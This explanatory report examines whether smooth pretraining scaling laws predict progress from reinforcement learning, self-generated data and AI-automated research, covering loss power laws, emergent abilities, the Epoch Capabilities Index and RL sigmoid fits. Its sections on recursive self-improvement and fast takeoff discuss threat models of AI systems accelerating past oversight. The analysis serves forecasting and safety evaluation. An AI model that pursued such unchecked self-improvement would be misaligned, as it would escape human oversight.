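# Whether smooth pretraining scaling predicts progress driven by reinforcement learning and AI self-improvement

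## What is smooth scaling, and where has it been observed?

Smooth scaling is the tendency of language models to improve along a regular curve as developers give them more computing power, more data or a larger network. AI companies use these curves to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. People who worry about the dangers of AI also rely on them, because if abilities rise along a curve, evaluators can hope to anticipate dangerous ones and test for them in time. However, the best-studied curves come from training models to predict text, and much recent progress comes from other sources, including reinforcement learning, data that models generate themselves, and AI systems that help with AI research. It is still disputed whether the curves for text prediction can help predict progress from these other sources.

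### Loss, perplexity and computing power

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through a large body of text and at each point predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by giving every possible token a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

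The pretraining loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions on text it did not train on. The error for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The error is 0 if that probability was 1, and about 2.30 if it was 0.1. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

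Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after pretraining. The model produces attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If a program can compute the score, by checking a mathematical answer or running code against its tests, researchers call the reward verifiable. A reasoning model has been trained with a lot of RL to write out long chains of thought before it answers.

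Researchers measure computing power, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a rule of thumb that the field still uses, C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. By this rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOPs.

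### The power law for loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to an input such as compute. For pretraining the usual form is

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the compute, and E, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. E is a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect predictor would make errors of this average size. The second term is the part of the loss that more compute can remove, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same factor, 10^(−b).

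Kaplan and colleagues fitted the formula without a floor (E = 0) and found b to be about 0.050. With their constants, one petaflop/s-day of compute (8.64 × 10^19 operations) gives a loss of about 2.66, or a perplexity of 14.3. Ten petaflop/s-days cut the loss by 11 percent, to 2.37, and bring the perplexity down to 10.7. A hundred give a loss of 2.11 and a perplexity of 8.3. These reductions are small and shrink in absolute terms, but a developer can calculate them beforehand.

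The experiments behind these numbers used transformers, the network design of nearly all modern language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered once its size was fixed. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell along with loss on the training distribution, and the gap between them stayed roughly constant. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of the curve, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

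Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The compute law follows from this one. Compute is proportional to N times D, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model only on less text. At the best trade-off, the two removable terms keep a fixed ratio, so both shrink as the same power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α + β).

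Both groups found that loss falls smoothly, but they disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about the same factor, a little over three. They attributed part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training. The earlier experiments had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, regardless of length, which made short runs perform worse than necessary. To test their recommendation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and four times its data. Chinchilla's perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher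 (lower is better), and it did better on nearly every other test.

A scaling law therefore reflects the training recipe as much as any natural regularity. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) also show this in *Small-Scale Experiments*, using models of 4 to 268 million parameters. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no scaling law, but with 256 combinations they found an accurate one. The smooth curve describes the best-tuned runs, so an experimenter who tries too few settings can miss it.

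OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict the final loss on a body of internal code. The prediction was very close. OpenAI also tried to predict a measure closer to ability, the pass rate on a set of Python programming problems called HumanEval, meaning the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. For this forecast, it set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the group forecasts were good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The fit could also use only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, given enough attempts, so it left out the problems most relevant to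 detecting a new ability.

### Three relations that people call smooth

The GPT-4 forecasts mix two relations, how loss changes with compute and how a model's score changes with compute on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks). A third relation is how the capability of the best available model changes over time, which is what most people mean by the pace of AI progress. Any of the three can be regular while the others are not.

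Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, very few of which involve, say, multiplication. It can therefore fall steadily while multiplication scores stay at zero for years and then jump within one generation of models. Scores can also rise without a matching fall in loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares models trained on different collections of web text. When loss was measured on program code, one group of models did much better than another on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, even at a worse loss. The difference vanished when loss was measured on ordinary web text.

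Progress over calendar time also depends on factors that neither compute curve includes, such as how fast companies buy chips and how fast their methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimate that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If spending on compute stalled, scores could stay exactly on their compute curve while yearly progress slowed a great deal. Steady progress over time doesn't establish a compute scaling law either, because a series of unrelated inventions arriving at even intervals would produce the same trend.

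Forecasters learned early that time and compute are only loosely related. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted the best scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. On average, they expected 57.1 percent by June 2022 and 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla reached 67.6 percent in March 2022, using no more compute than Gopher, which had scored 60.0 percent.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

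*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which scores did not rise smoothly with compute. It calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs. Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10^23. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings in context, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google later beat chance with PaLM, a model of broadly the same kind trained with several times more compute.

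Wei and colleagues anticipated a possible objection and measured the loss on the correct answer, as well as the score, for six of the tasks where scores jumped. The loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this into a general explanation. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, which rises smoothly with scale. If the test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, the expected score is roughly p^L. For a five-digit answer, p = 0.5 gives a score of 3 percent, p = 0.7 gives 17 percent and p = 0.9 gives 59 percent. The plotted score therefore appears to jump even though p rises smoothly.

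"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. Improvement was smooth when answers were scored by the number of wrong digits instead of having to be perfect. Even under the strict metric, using many more test questions showed that the small models performed above chance; earlier tests had too few questions to detect their rare successes. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

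This argument is convincing for arithmetic, but less so for emergence in general. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, and the models still began to improve only once their pretraining loss had dropped below a certain value. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that addition models that differed only in their random starting conditions fell into two separate clusters, good and bad, even under a continuous metric. If large models behave the same way, the size at which a jump appears may depend partly on luck when only one model is trained at each size.

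A program with 95 percent of its tokens right is of little use to someone who needs it to work. For many abilities that matter, including dangerous ones, the relevant metric is all-or-nothing, and scores on it do rise steeply. If the mirage argument is right, forecasters may be able to anticipate that rise by tracking per-token accuracy, p.

### Why scores are hard to predict from loss

A later paper with the same first author, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), cast doubt on that hope. It traced multiple-choice scores back to the probabilities from which evaluators compute them, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The evaluator takes the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, converts it to a probability, divides that by the total probability of the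 available answers, and finally checks whether the correct answer ranks highest.

The correlation with training compute weakens at each step from log-probability to accuracy. For about 90 percent of the questions in a science exam, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. After the division, this was true of only about 40 percent, and the share was lower still for accuracy.

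Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on how the model distributes probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has nearly all of it, the model picks that option instead. A forecaster who knows exactly how the 0.4 will grow still cannot tell which case will occur. These fluctuations do not cancel out over many questions, because picking the top answer is not a linear operation. Using the Brier score, a continuous measure that had removed jumps in the mirage paper, did not restore predictability.

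Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good scaling on average. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, showed smooth, predictable improvement as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend. Small choices in experimental set-up could change the result. For example, performance on one common-sense quiz followed a clean trend in one laboratory's set-up but went up and down in another's. The sample consists of fairly small research models, so the exact share may not carry over to the largest systems. Still, pretraining loss has followed a much more regular curve than performance on the tasks people want models to do.

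### How a capability index is built

One reason to combine benchmarks is that averages over many of them tend to follow smoother trends than single benchmarks do. Another is that each benchmark is useful only for a short time. A test can't be used to compare models when they all score 0 percent or all score 100 percent, and models have progressed quickly between those extremes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, joins many such short periods into one scale. It borrows from the statistics of school examinations, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m gets one number for capability, C_m. Each benchmark b gets a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, s_b, for how quickly scores rise once models come within reach of it. In its simplest version the expected score is

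score = σ(s_b · (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 140 should score 50 percent, one at 150 about 88 percent, and one at 130 about 12 percent. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through others that overlap with both. The version that Ho and colleagues published covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, known as AECI.

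The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index began, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the research group METR. Individual scores can be uncertain by more than that. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9, with a range from 146.6 to 152.6, which is wider than five points. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, has since made the error estimates more reliable.

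The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or compute, so the method doesn't force the index to rise in a straight line over time. But one number per model is a drastic simplification, and the index has the same faults as its benchmarks, including developers' habit of training for the test.

### Prediction within a regime and across regimes

In this report, a regime is a period or setting in which one source of improvement dominates. That source may be pretraining, RL, self-generated data, or AI-automated research, in which AI systems do a substantial share of the work of improving later ones. Predicting within a regime means fitting a curve to the early part of one kind of training and forecasting the later part of the same kind. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is a pure example, since the small models used for the forecast were trained with the same method as GPT-4. Predicting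 across regimes means using a curve from one kind of training to forecast progress that comes from another.

Success in predicting the results of pretraining is weak evidence that progress driven by RL can be predicted too. Even within pretraining, according to the work that Lourie, Cho and colleagues build on, models with the same loss have the same abilities so long as the pretraining data stays the same. RL departs from that condition more than a change of corpus does. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model in pretraining learns from a fixed distribution of data, whereas in RL the data changes with the model's own behaviour, and the reward need not vary smoothly. RL may well have regular scaling curves of its own, but a forecaster would not know their slope from pretraining runs alone.

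The ECI record contains a trend break, a lasting change of slope with no sudden jump. The best available score rose in a roughly straight line until 2024, then in another roughly straight line about twice as steep. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dates the change to the middle or later part of that year, around the arrival of reasoning models. Each line would have given good forecasts within its own period, but extending the first would have badly underestimated scores in the second. There has since been a departure from the second line too. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

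## Why might smoothness not carry over from next-token prediction?

Some writers on AI accept that pretraining follows regular curves, but deny that this is a reason to expect regular progress from other sources. They think the regularity comes from the way pretraining works, and newer methods work differently. The parts of this argument are scattered over several forum posts and comments. Put together, they look like this:

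1. Pretraining loss falls smoothly because the training data stay fixed, every token provides a learning signal, and the loss is an average over a very large number of small skills.
2. RL, training on self-generated data and AI-automated research each lack at least one of these features.
3. If a regularity depends on certain conditions, seeing it where they hold is no reason to expect it where they fail.
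4. Therefore, smooth pretraining curves are no reason to expect smooth or predictable progress from the newer sources.

Some forum commenters have argued that a scaling law mostly reflects the data, so a slow, smooth law for text may not hold elsewhere, and that much better data from RL could disrupt gradual improvement. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a forum post from about 2022, pointed out that almost all known scaling laws described language models trained to predict text. It reported no known scaling laws for self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself. Researchers have since fitted curves to RL runs on language models.

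Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects a very different learning algorithm to replace language models, and says this would make today's curves for performance against compute "just irrelevant". As evidence that algorithms differ in this way, he cites measurements by Kaplan and colleagues, in which transformers and an older network design, the LSTM, followed different curves. But his argument doesn't cover RL on language models, which he doesn't think will lead to superintelligence. His example also supports only half of the conclusion, because both kinds of network improved smoothly. A forecaster could have predicted the performance of each from its own smaller versions, but not from the other network's curve.

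In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that human brains are three or four times larger than those of other primates but have much the same anatomy. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet a huge gap in ability opened quickly by the standards of evolution. This suggests that ability can change sharply even while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. That could happen during pretraining as well, so this challenge is separate from the question of whether smoothness carries over from pretraining.

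### What makes pretraining smooth?

Pretraining text exists before training starts, and nothing the model does changes it. Small and large models in a scaling experiment are therefore trained on the same task, and their losses measure progress on it.

The model also learns something from nearly every token, even when its prediction is very wrong. Suppose it raises the probability of the correct token from one in a million to one in 100,000. It will still almost never choose that token, but its error falls from 13.8 to 11.5, and training can build on the improvement. A run on 1.4 trillion tokens grades a prediction in this way for each token.

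Finally, the loss is an average over many different things that a model can learn. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how abrupt learning of individual skills could add up to a smooth curve. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it acquires the most useful ones first. If k is a skill's place in this order, the share of examples that need it is

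p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

so common skills come up constantly and rare ones hardly ever. On examples that need a particular skill, the loss is b before the model learns it and a afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n skills, its average loss is approximately

L_n ≈ a + c·n^(−α)

where c is a constant. This has the same form as the scaling law with a floor.

If α = 1, b = 1 and a = 0, the most common skill comes up in 61 percent of examples, the second in 15 percent and the tenth in 0.6 percent. A model with ten skills has an average loss of 0.058. With a hundred skills the loss is 0.0060, and with a thousand it is 0.00061, so each tenfold increase in skills cuts the loss to about a tenth. When the model learns the hundredth skill, the loss on examples that need it immediately drops from 1 to 0. But these are only 0.006 percent of all examples, so the average loss falls only from 0.00611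 to 0.00605.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a network ten times larger has room for ten times as many skills. They also assume that a skill must appear in the training data a certain number of times before a model learns it. With α = 1, ten times more data teaches only about three times as many skills, because the later ones are rarer.

### How well does the quantization model fit?

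Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea by training small networks on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether a string of 100 bits had an odd or even number of ones in three particular positions. Extra bits identified the subtask, and some subtasks were far more common than others, following a power law. The loss on a single subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, but the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly with more training examples, more training steps and larger networks, roughly as the theory predicted.

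Real language models fit less closely. The researchers studied seven models from the Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding token embeddings. Average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 for the six smallest models, but not for the largest. On some individual tokens, the loss dropped abruptly at one model size. More often it fell at several sizes, which could mean that predicting most tokens requires many skills, or that learning has no separate steps. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the second explanation may be simpler.

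*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) also looked for the skills directly. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose predictions seemed to rely on the same parameters. One group, for instance, consisted of tokens that continued a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, uncertain by at least 0.2, compared with the −1.08 that the theory implied. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) later reported that the quantization model accurately predicts the exponent for network size but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

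The separate-skills model is a possible explanation of smooth scaling, but it isn't established. A rival theory derives the power law from the number of dimensions along which the data vary, without assuming separate skills. If smooth scaling comes from how neural networks approximate complicated functions in general, more of the smoothness might remain when the training method changes.

Even within the quantization model, averaging is not enough to produce a smooth curve. If the 500 subtasks were all equally common and equally hard, the network would see enough examples of each at about the same time, and the average loss would fall suddenly. The curve is smooth only because the subtasks become learnable at widely spread points. Human writing seems to provide that spread, but the tasks a company puts together for RL may or may not.

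### What changes with reinforcement learning?

In RL, the training data changes as the model changes. If the model starts checking its answers, for example, its later attempts will contain more checking, and training can reward the kinds that work. A developer can't examine this later data beforehand, because the model that will produce it doesn't exist yet.

Reinforcement learning also provides much less feedback per token than next-token prediction. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before a program marks its answer right or wrong, and that mark carries at most one bit of information. If the chance of success rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, a model that makes a thousand attempts will almost certainly score zero both before and after, so training can't reinforce the improvement. Developers can reduce this problem by giving partial credit or starting with easier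 tasks, but then the shape of the performance curve depends partly on how they design the rewards.

Pass rates also have a ceiling, so progress on a fixed set of problems must level off as it approaches 100 percent. Pretraining loss has a floor, but ordinary text draws on so many rare skills that loss can keep falling over many orders of magnitude of compute. In RL, developers have to keep finding harder problems, and progress on these may follow a different curve, which a forecast made from the old problems would not include.

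### What changes with self-generated data and automated research?

When developers train a model on text that it or an earlier model wrote, they can keep the learning signal at every token, but they lose the outside source of data. Mistakes in that text enter the training set, and a later model may learn them.

The quantization model also suggests that a language model that has learned only the first n skills will rarely write text that demonstrates skill n + 1, so its own writing contains few examples of what it still needs to learn. Something else has to add information, such as a program that checks the answers and throws out the wrong ones. Progress would then depend on how good the checking was and how often the model got a hard problem right by luck, neither of which appears in a pretraining scaling law.

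*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* guessed, with 65 percent confidence, that if developers repeated such training round after round, each round would usually bring less improvement than the one before. It cited no measurements of this. If gains did shrink, a forecast based on the first few rounds would be too optimistic, even without any sudden event.

AI-automated research differs more fundamentally from next-token prediction, because it has no single dataset or loss. It changes how fast methods improve, which compute curves don't measure. A better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, so the time between model generations could keep shrinking even if every training run landed exactly on its predicted compute curve. Whether the process speeds up or dies out depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, which researchers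 try to estimate with models of automated research.

People have also used the pretraining curves as evidence against a sudden takeoff. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* argues that loss falls so slowly with compute that each further gain takes much more compute than the last. It also argues that returns are unlikely to rise sharply just above human level, because the exponents of the scaling laws stay nearly constant over many orders of magnitude. The post acknowledges that this depends on how much a lower loss helps a system obtain more compute. Anyone who accepts the four-step argument has to discount this reasoning too, because it also uses pretraining curves to forecast a different process.

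### Arguments for gradual progress that do not rely on pretraining

The best-known case for gradual progress, Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), predates the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so somebody will usually build the worse one first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be very powerful, and people would already be using it widely when the better one arrived. From this, Christiano forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

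This argument depends on effort and competition. When many people are trying to improve something, they tend to find the easy gains early, which leaves fewer large ones to discover all at once. Features that nobody is trying to improve can change much faster. Christiano explains the difference between humans and chimpanzees this way. Evolution didn't select our ancestors for their ability to build technology, so that ability could appear quickly as a side effect of other changes. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful.

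Christiano's argument about the economy doesn't depend on next-token prediction, so it could be sound even if all four steps above are correct. It may apply especially well to RL, since developers can choose tasks that resemble the work their customers want done. But it does not give the slope of any curve, so a company that accepts it could still be unable to predict how well its next RL run will turn out.

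Yudkowsky objects that similar designs can have very different effects. Two nuclear reactors may be almost identical, but if each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions in one and 1.001 in the other, the reaction dies out in the first and grows in the second. Also, even if a slightly worse version comes first, it could appear several years before the better one or only a week before.

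Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in lucrative technologies, though he lists exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He mainly replies that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove. Something has to be holding progress back, so a defender of gradual progress cannot claim that developers will have exploited every ingredient early, even though the claim can be made for any one of them. Byrnes sees no such bottleneck for brain-like AI. He guesses that training a human-level system would take about one gaming graphics card, and that going from a first impressive system to superintelligence might need no more than 30 person-years of research.

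That reply is a much weaker objection to expecting gradual progress from RL on language models. These systems need a great deal of compute, and developers have to create tasks and reliable ways of scoring them. Any of these could slow progress. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* adds that developers can combine RL with imitation of human data in practically any kind of AI, which would make the transition smoother. They already do this when they apply RL to a pretrained language model.

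### Would averaging make reinforcement learning smooth?

Averaging could smooth RL progress as it smooths pretraining. Suppose a model learns each of 1,000 tasks suddenly, at some particular amount of RL compute. If these amounts are spread evenly on a log scale over a thousandfold range, the average score rises by about 33 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. If they all lie within a single doubling, the average rises from 0 to 100 percent during that doubling.

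A model is more likely to improve at several tasks at about the same time if they depend on the same skill. For example, learning to notice its own mistakes might make it better at programming, mathematics and planning. Michaud and colleagues treated skills as independent, but acknowledged that a network of dependencies might be more realistic. Byrnes's belief in a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is an extreme version of this idea, in which one discovery makes almost everything else learnable. How far tasks share prerequisites is therefore a crux between people who expect RL progress to be smooth on average and people who don't.

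As with pretraining loss, though, a smooth average can hide jumps in individual abilities, including dangerous ones. Each of the 1,000 evenly spread tasks still goes from impossible to easy without warning.

Large projects may also smooth progress by combining many small changes. Christiano argues that single key insights have mattered relatively little in past applications of AI. If a new model combines dozens of changes to its data, rewards, software and hardware, and none of them accounts for much of the gain, the total can grow steadily even though nobody could have predicted any one change. The same could be true when AI systems do the research. This argument is weakest in assuming that no single change dominates. In a note added to his post in July 2026, Byrnes says it is somewhat misleading to describe language-model progress, as many people do, as a long tail of small algorithmic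 improvements that add up to a very large gain.

### Losing a reason for smoothness is not a reason for jumps

Even if the four-step argument succeeds, it only removes one reason to expect smooth progress. Concluding that jumps are likely requires another premise, such as that many abilities share a prerequisite or that improvements in AI research quickly lead to more improvements. Without one, a forecaster should allow for a wider range of outcomes in both directions, including slower progress. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* took slower progress seriously. It treated DeepMind and OpenAI's apparent move from scaling RL to scaling language models as weak evidence that RL scaled worse. AI companies have since returned to RL on a large scale.

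The third step is also a little too strong. Researchers have found power laws for images and sound as well as text, and in more than one kind of network, which makes it somewhat more plausible that deep learning scales smoothly in general. But most of those experiments, like next-token prediction, used fixed data with a known target for every example, so they are better evidence about other kinds of prediction than about RL.

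Gradual progress can also be very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though it has no sudden drops at the scale of a millimetre. The essay discusses Tom Davidson's forecast, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

Progress counts as a jump only relative to an earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. For example, it identifies a discontinuity in computer chess in 2007 worth a little over five years of earlier progress.

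Like the ECI, METR's trend in task length changed slope without jumping. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) considers whether progress would slow down if models had to learn by running experiments or acting in the world. It finds no sign of a slowdown in METR's measurements, where the trend grew steeper as models became more agentic, meaning better able to act on their own over many steps. This is only weak evidence that curves do not carry over between regimes, because companies' spending also changed.

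### What evidence would favour each side?

The two sides expect different things in several places where researchers can look.

| Where to look | Evidence that smoothness carries over | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Large RL runs | Small runs with the same method predict the results well | Results often fall far from such predictions |
| The arrival of a new training method | The capability trend keeps its earlier slope | The slope or level changes and does not return |
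| Individual abilities | Models acquire them at widely spread amounts of compute | Many unrelated abilities improve together after one change |
| Repeated training on self-generated data | Gains in early rounds predict gains in later ones | Gains stop or errors build up without earlier signs |
| AI-automated research | Equal gains take about as long as the old trend implies | The time needed shrinks or grows well beyond the old trend |

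The results could easily be mixed: small RL runs might predict large ones while the overall trend still changes slope whenever a new method arrives. Evidence for jumps would include a single training run or research advance that produced as much progress as several years at the old rate, especially if a large increase in spending could not explain it. A failed forecast would not be specific enough to show a jump.

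## Do reinforcement learning runs on language models follow predictable curves?

Many RL runs follow predictable curves over a limited range. Since 2025, several research groups have fitted formulas to the early part of a run and then kept training to check the forecast. The forecasts have usually been close on mathematics problems when the training method was stable. However, most extend to only two or three times the compute used for the fit, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Forecasting a run's result before it starts is harder, and researchers have managed it mainly in small experiments.

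### What happens in one step of reinforcement learning?

The largest of these studies is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). In its standard set-up, each training step starts with 48 mathematics problems. The model writes 16 answers to each, 768 in total, with a long chain of thought before every final answer. A program then marks each final answer right or wrong.

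Next, the training system compares each score with the average for the same problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25, so each right answer has an "advantage" of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. GRPO, a widely used method, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the 16 scores, which is 0.43 here, to get +1.73 and −0.58.

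Finally, the system adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in the others less likely. All the tokens in an answer share one advantage, because the checking program doesn't identify which part of the reasoning helped. Most methods also cap each token's effect, so that a few odd answers don't skew the update.

If the model's 16 answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. It therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time, and this set changes as it improves. Khatri and colleagues leave problems with all-right or all-wrong answers out of each update, and they permanently drop a problem once the model solves it at least 90 percent of the time.

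### The sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on their experiments (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). They found that the pass rate of a stable run follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C units of RL compute, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the pass rate is halfway between R0 and A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

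The published constants for two runs of the same 8-billion-parameter model show how the formula works. With 768 answers per step, A was 0.610, B was 1.92 and Cmid was 2,542 GPU-hours. With 2,048 answers per step, A was 0.645, B was 1.70 and Cmid was 10,909. If both runs start from a pass rate of 30 percent, a figure chosen here only for illustration, the formula gives these pass rates:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | 768 answers per step | 2,048 answers per step |
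|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 57.9% | 42.8% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.7% |
| 32,000 | 60.8% | 59.7% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |

A developer who stopped both runs at 8,000 GPU-hours and compared scores would choose the smaller batch, which ends up worse. Fitted curves can prevent this mistake. Khatri and colleagues developed them mainly to choose between training methods, and combined the methods that did best into a recipe called ScaleRL.

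They then tested the forecasts on two long runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 45,000. In both cases, the later results were close to the forecast.

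The forecast depended heavily on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual form for pretraining, to the first half of the 8-billion-parameter run. The power law predicted that the pass rate would level off at 100 percent and the sigmoid predicted 64.5 percent. The actual figure was about 65 percent. A forecaster who assumed a pretraining-style power law would therefore have been badly wrong, even after fitting new constants to the run.

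But these tests came late in each run. According to the published constants, the 8-billion-parameter run had already made 93 percent of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours, and 98 percent at 100,000. The rise left to forecast between those points was therefore at most three percentage points, whatever the starting pass rate. Scout went from 90 to 98 percent of its eventual gain during its test. The tests therefore show that a fitted sigmoid can predict where a run will level off once it has begun to do so. They are much weaker evidence that the steep part of the curve can be forecast from the beginning of a run.

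### What does the sigmoid leave out?

The sigmoid describes stable runs, but many runs became unstable. The starting method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10 percent of the model's answers were exceeding the length limit. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours. With another method, GSPO, performance sometimes collapsed in the middle of training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model, but not for Scout. Khatri and colleagues set the unstable recipes aside and made their long forecasts with ScaleRL. Because the sigmoid doesn't account for breakdowns, anyone forecasting a new recipe would also have to estimate the chance of one.

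The fits also exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, when the pass rate climbs quickly and doesn't yet follow the sigmoid. This is a minor limitation for stable runs. When Khatri and colleagues included those hours in the fit for their longest run, the estimated ceiling stayed at 0.645.

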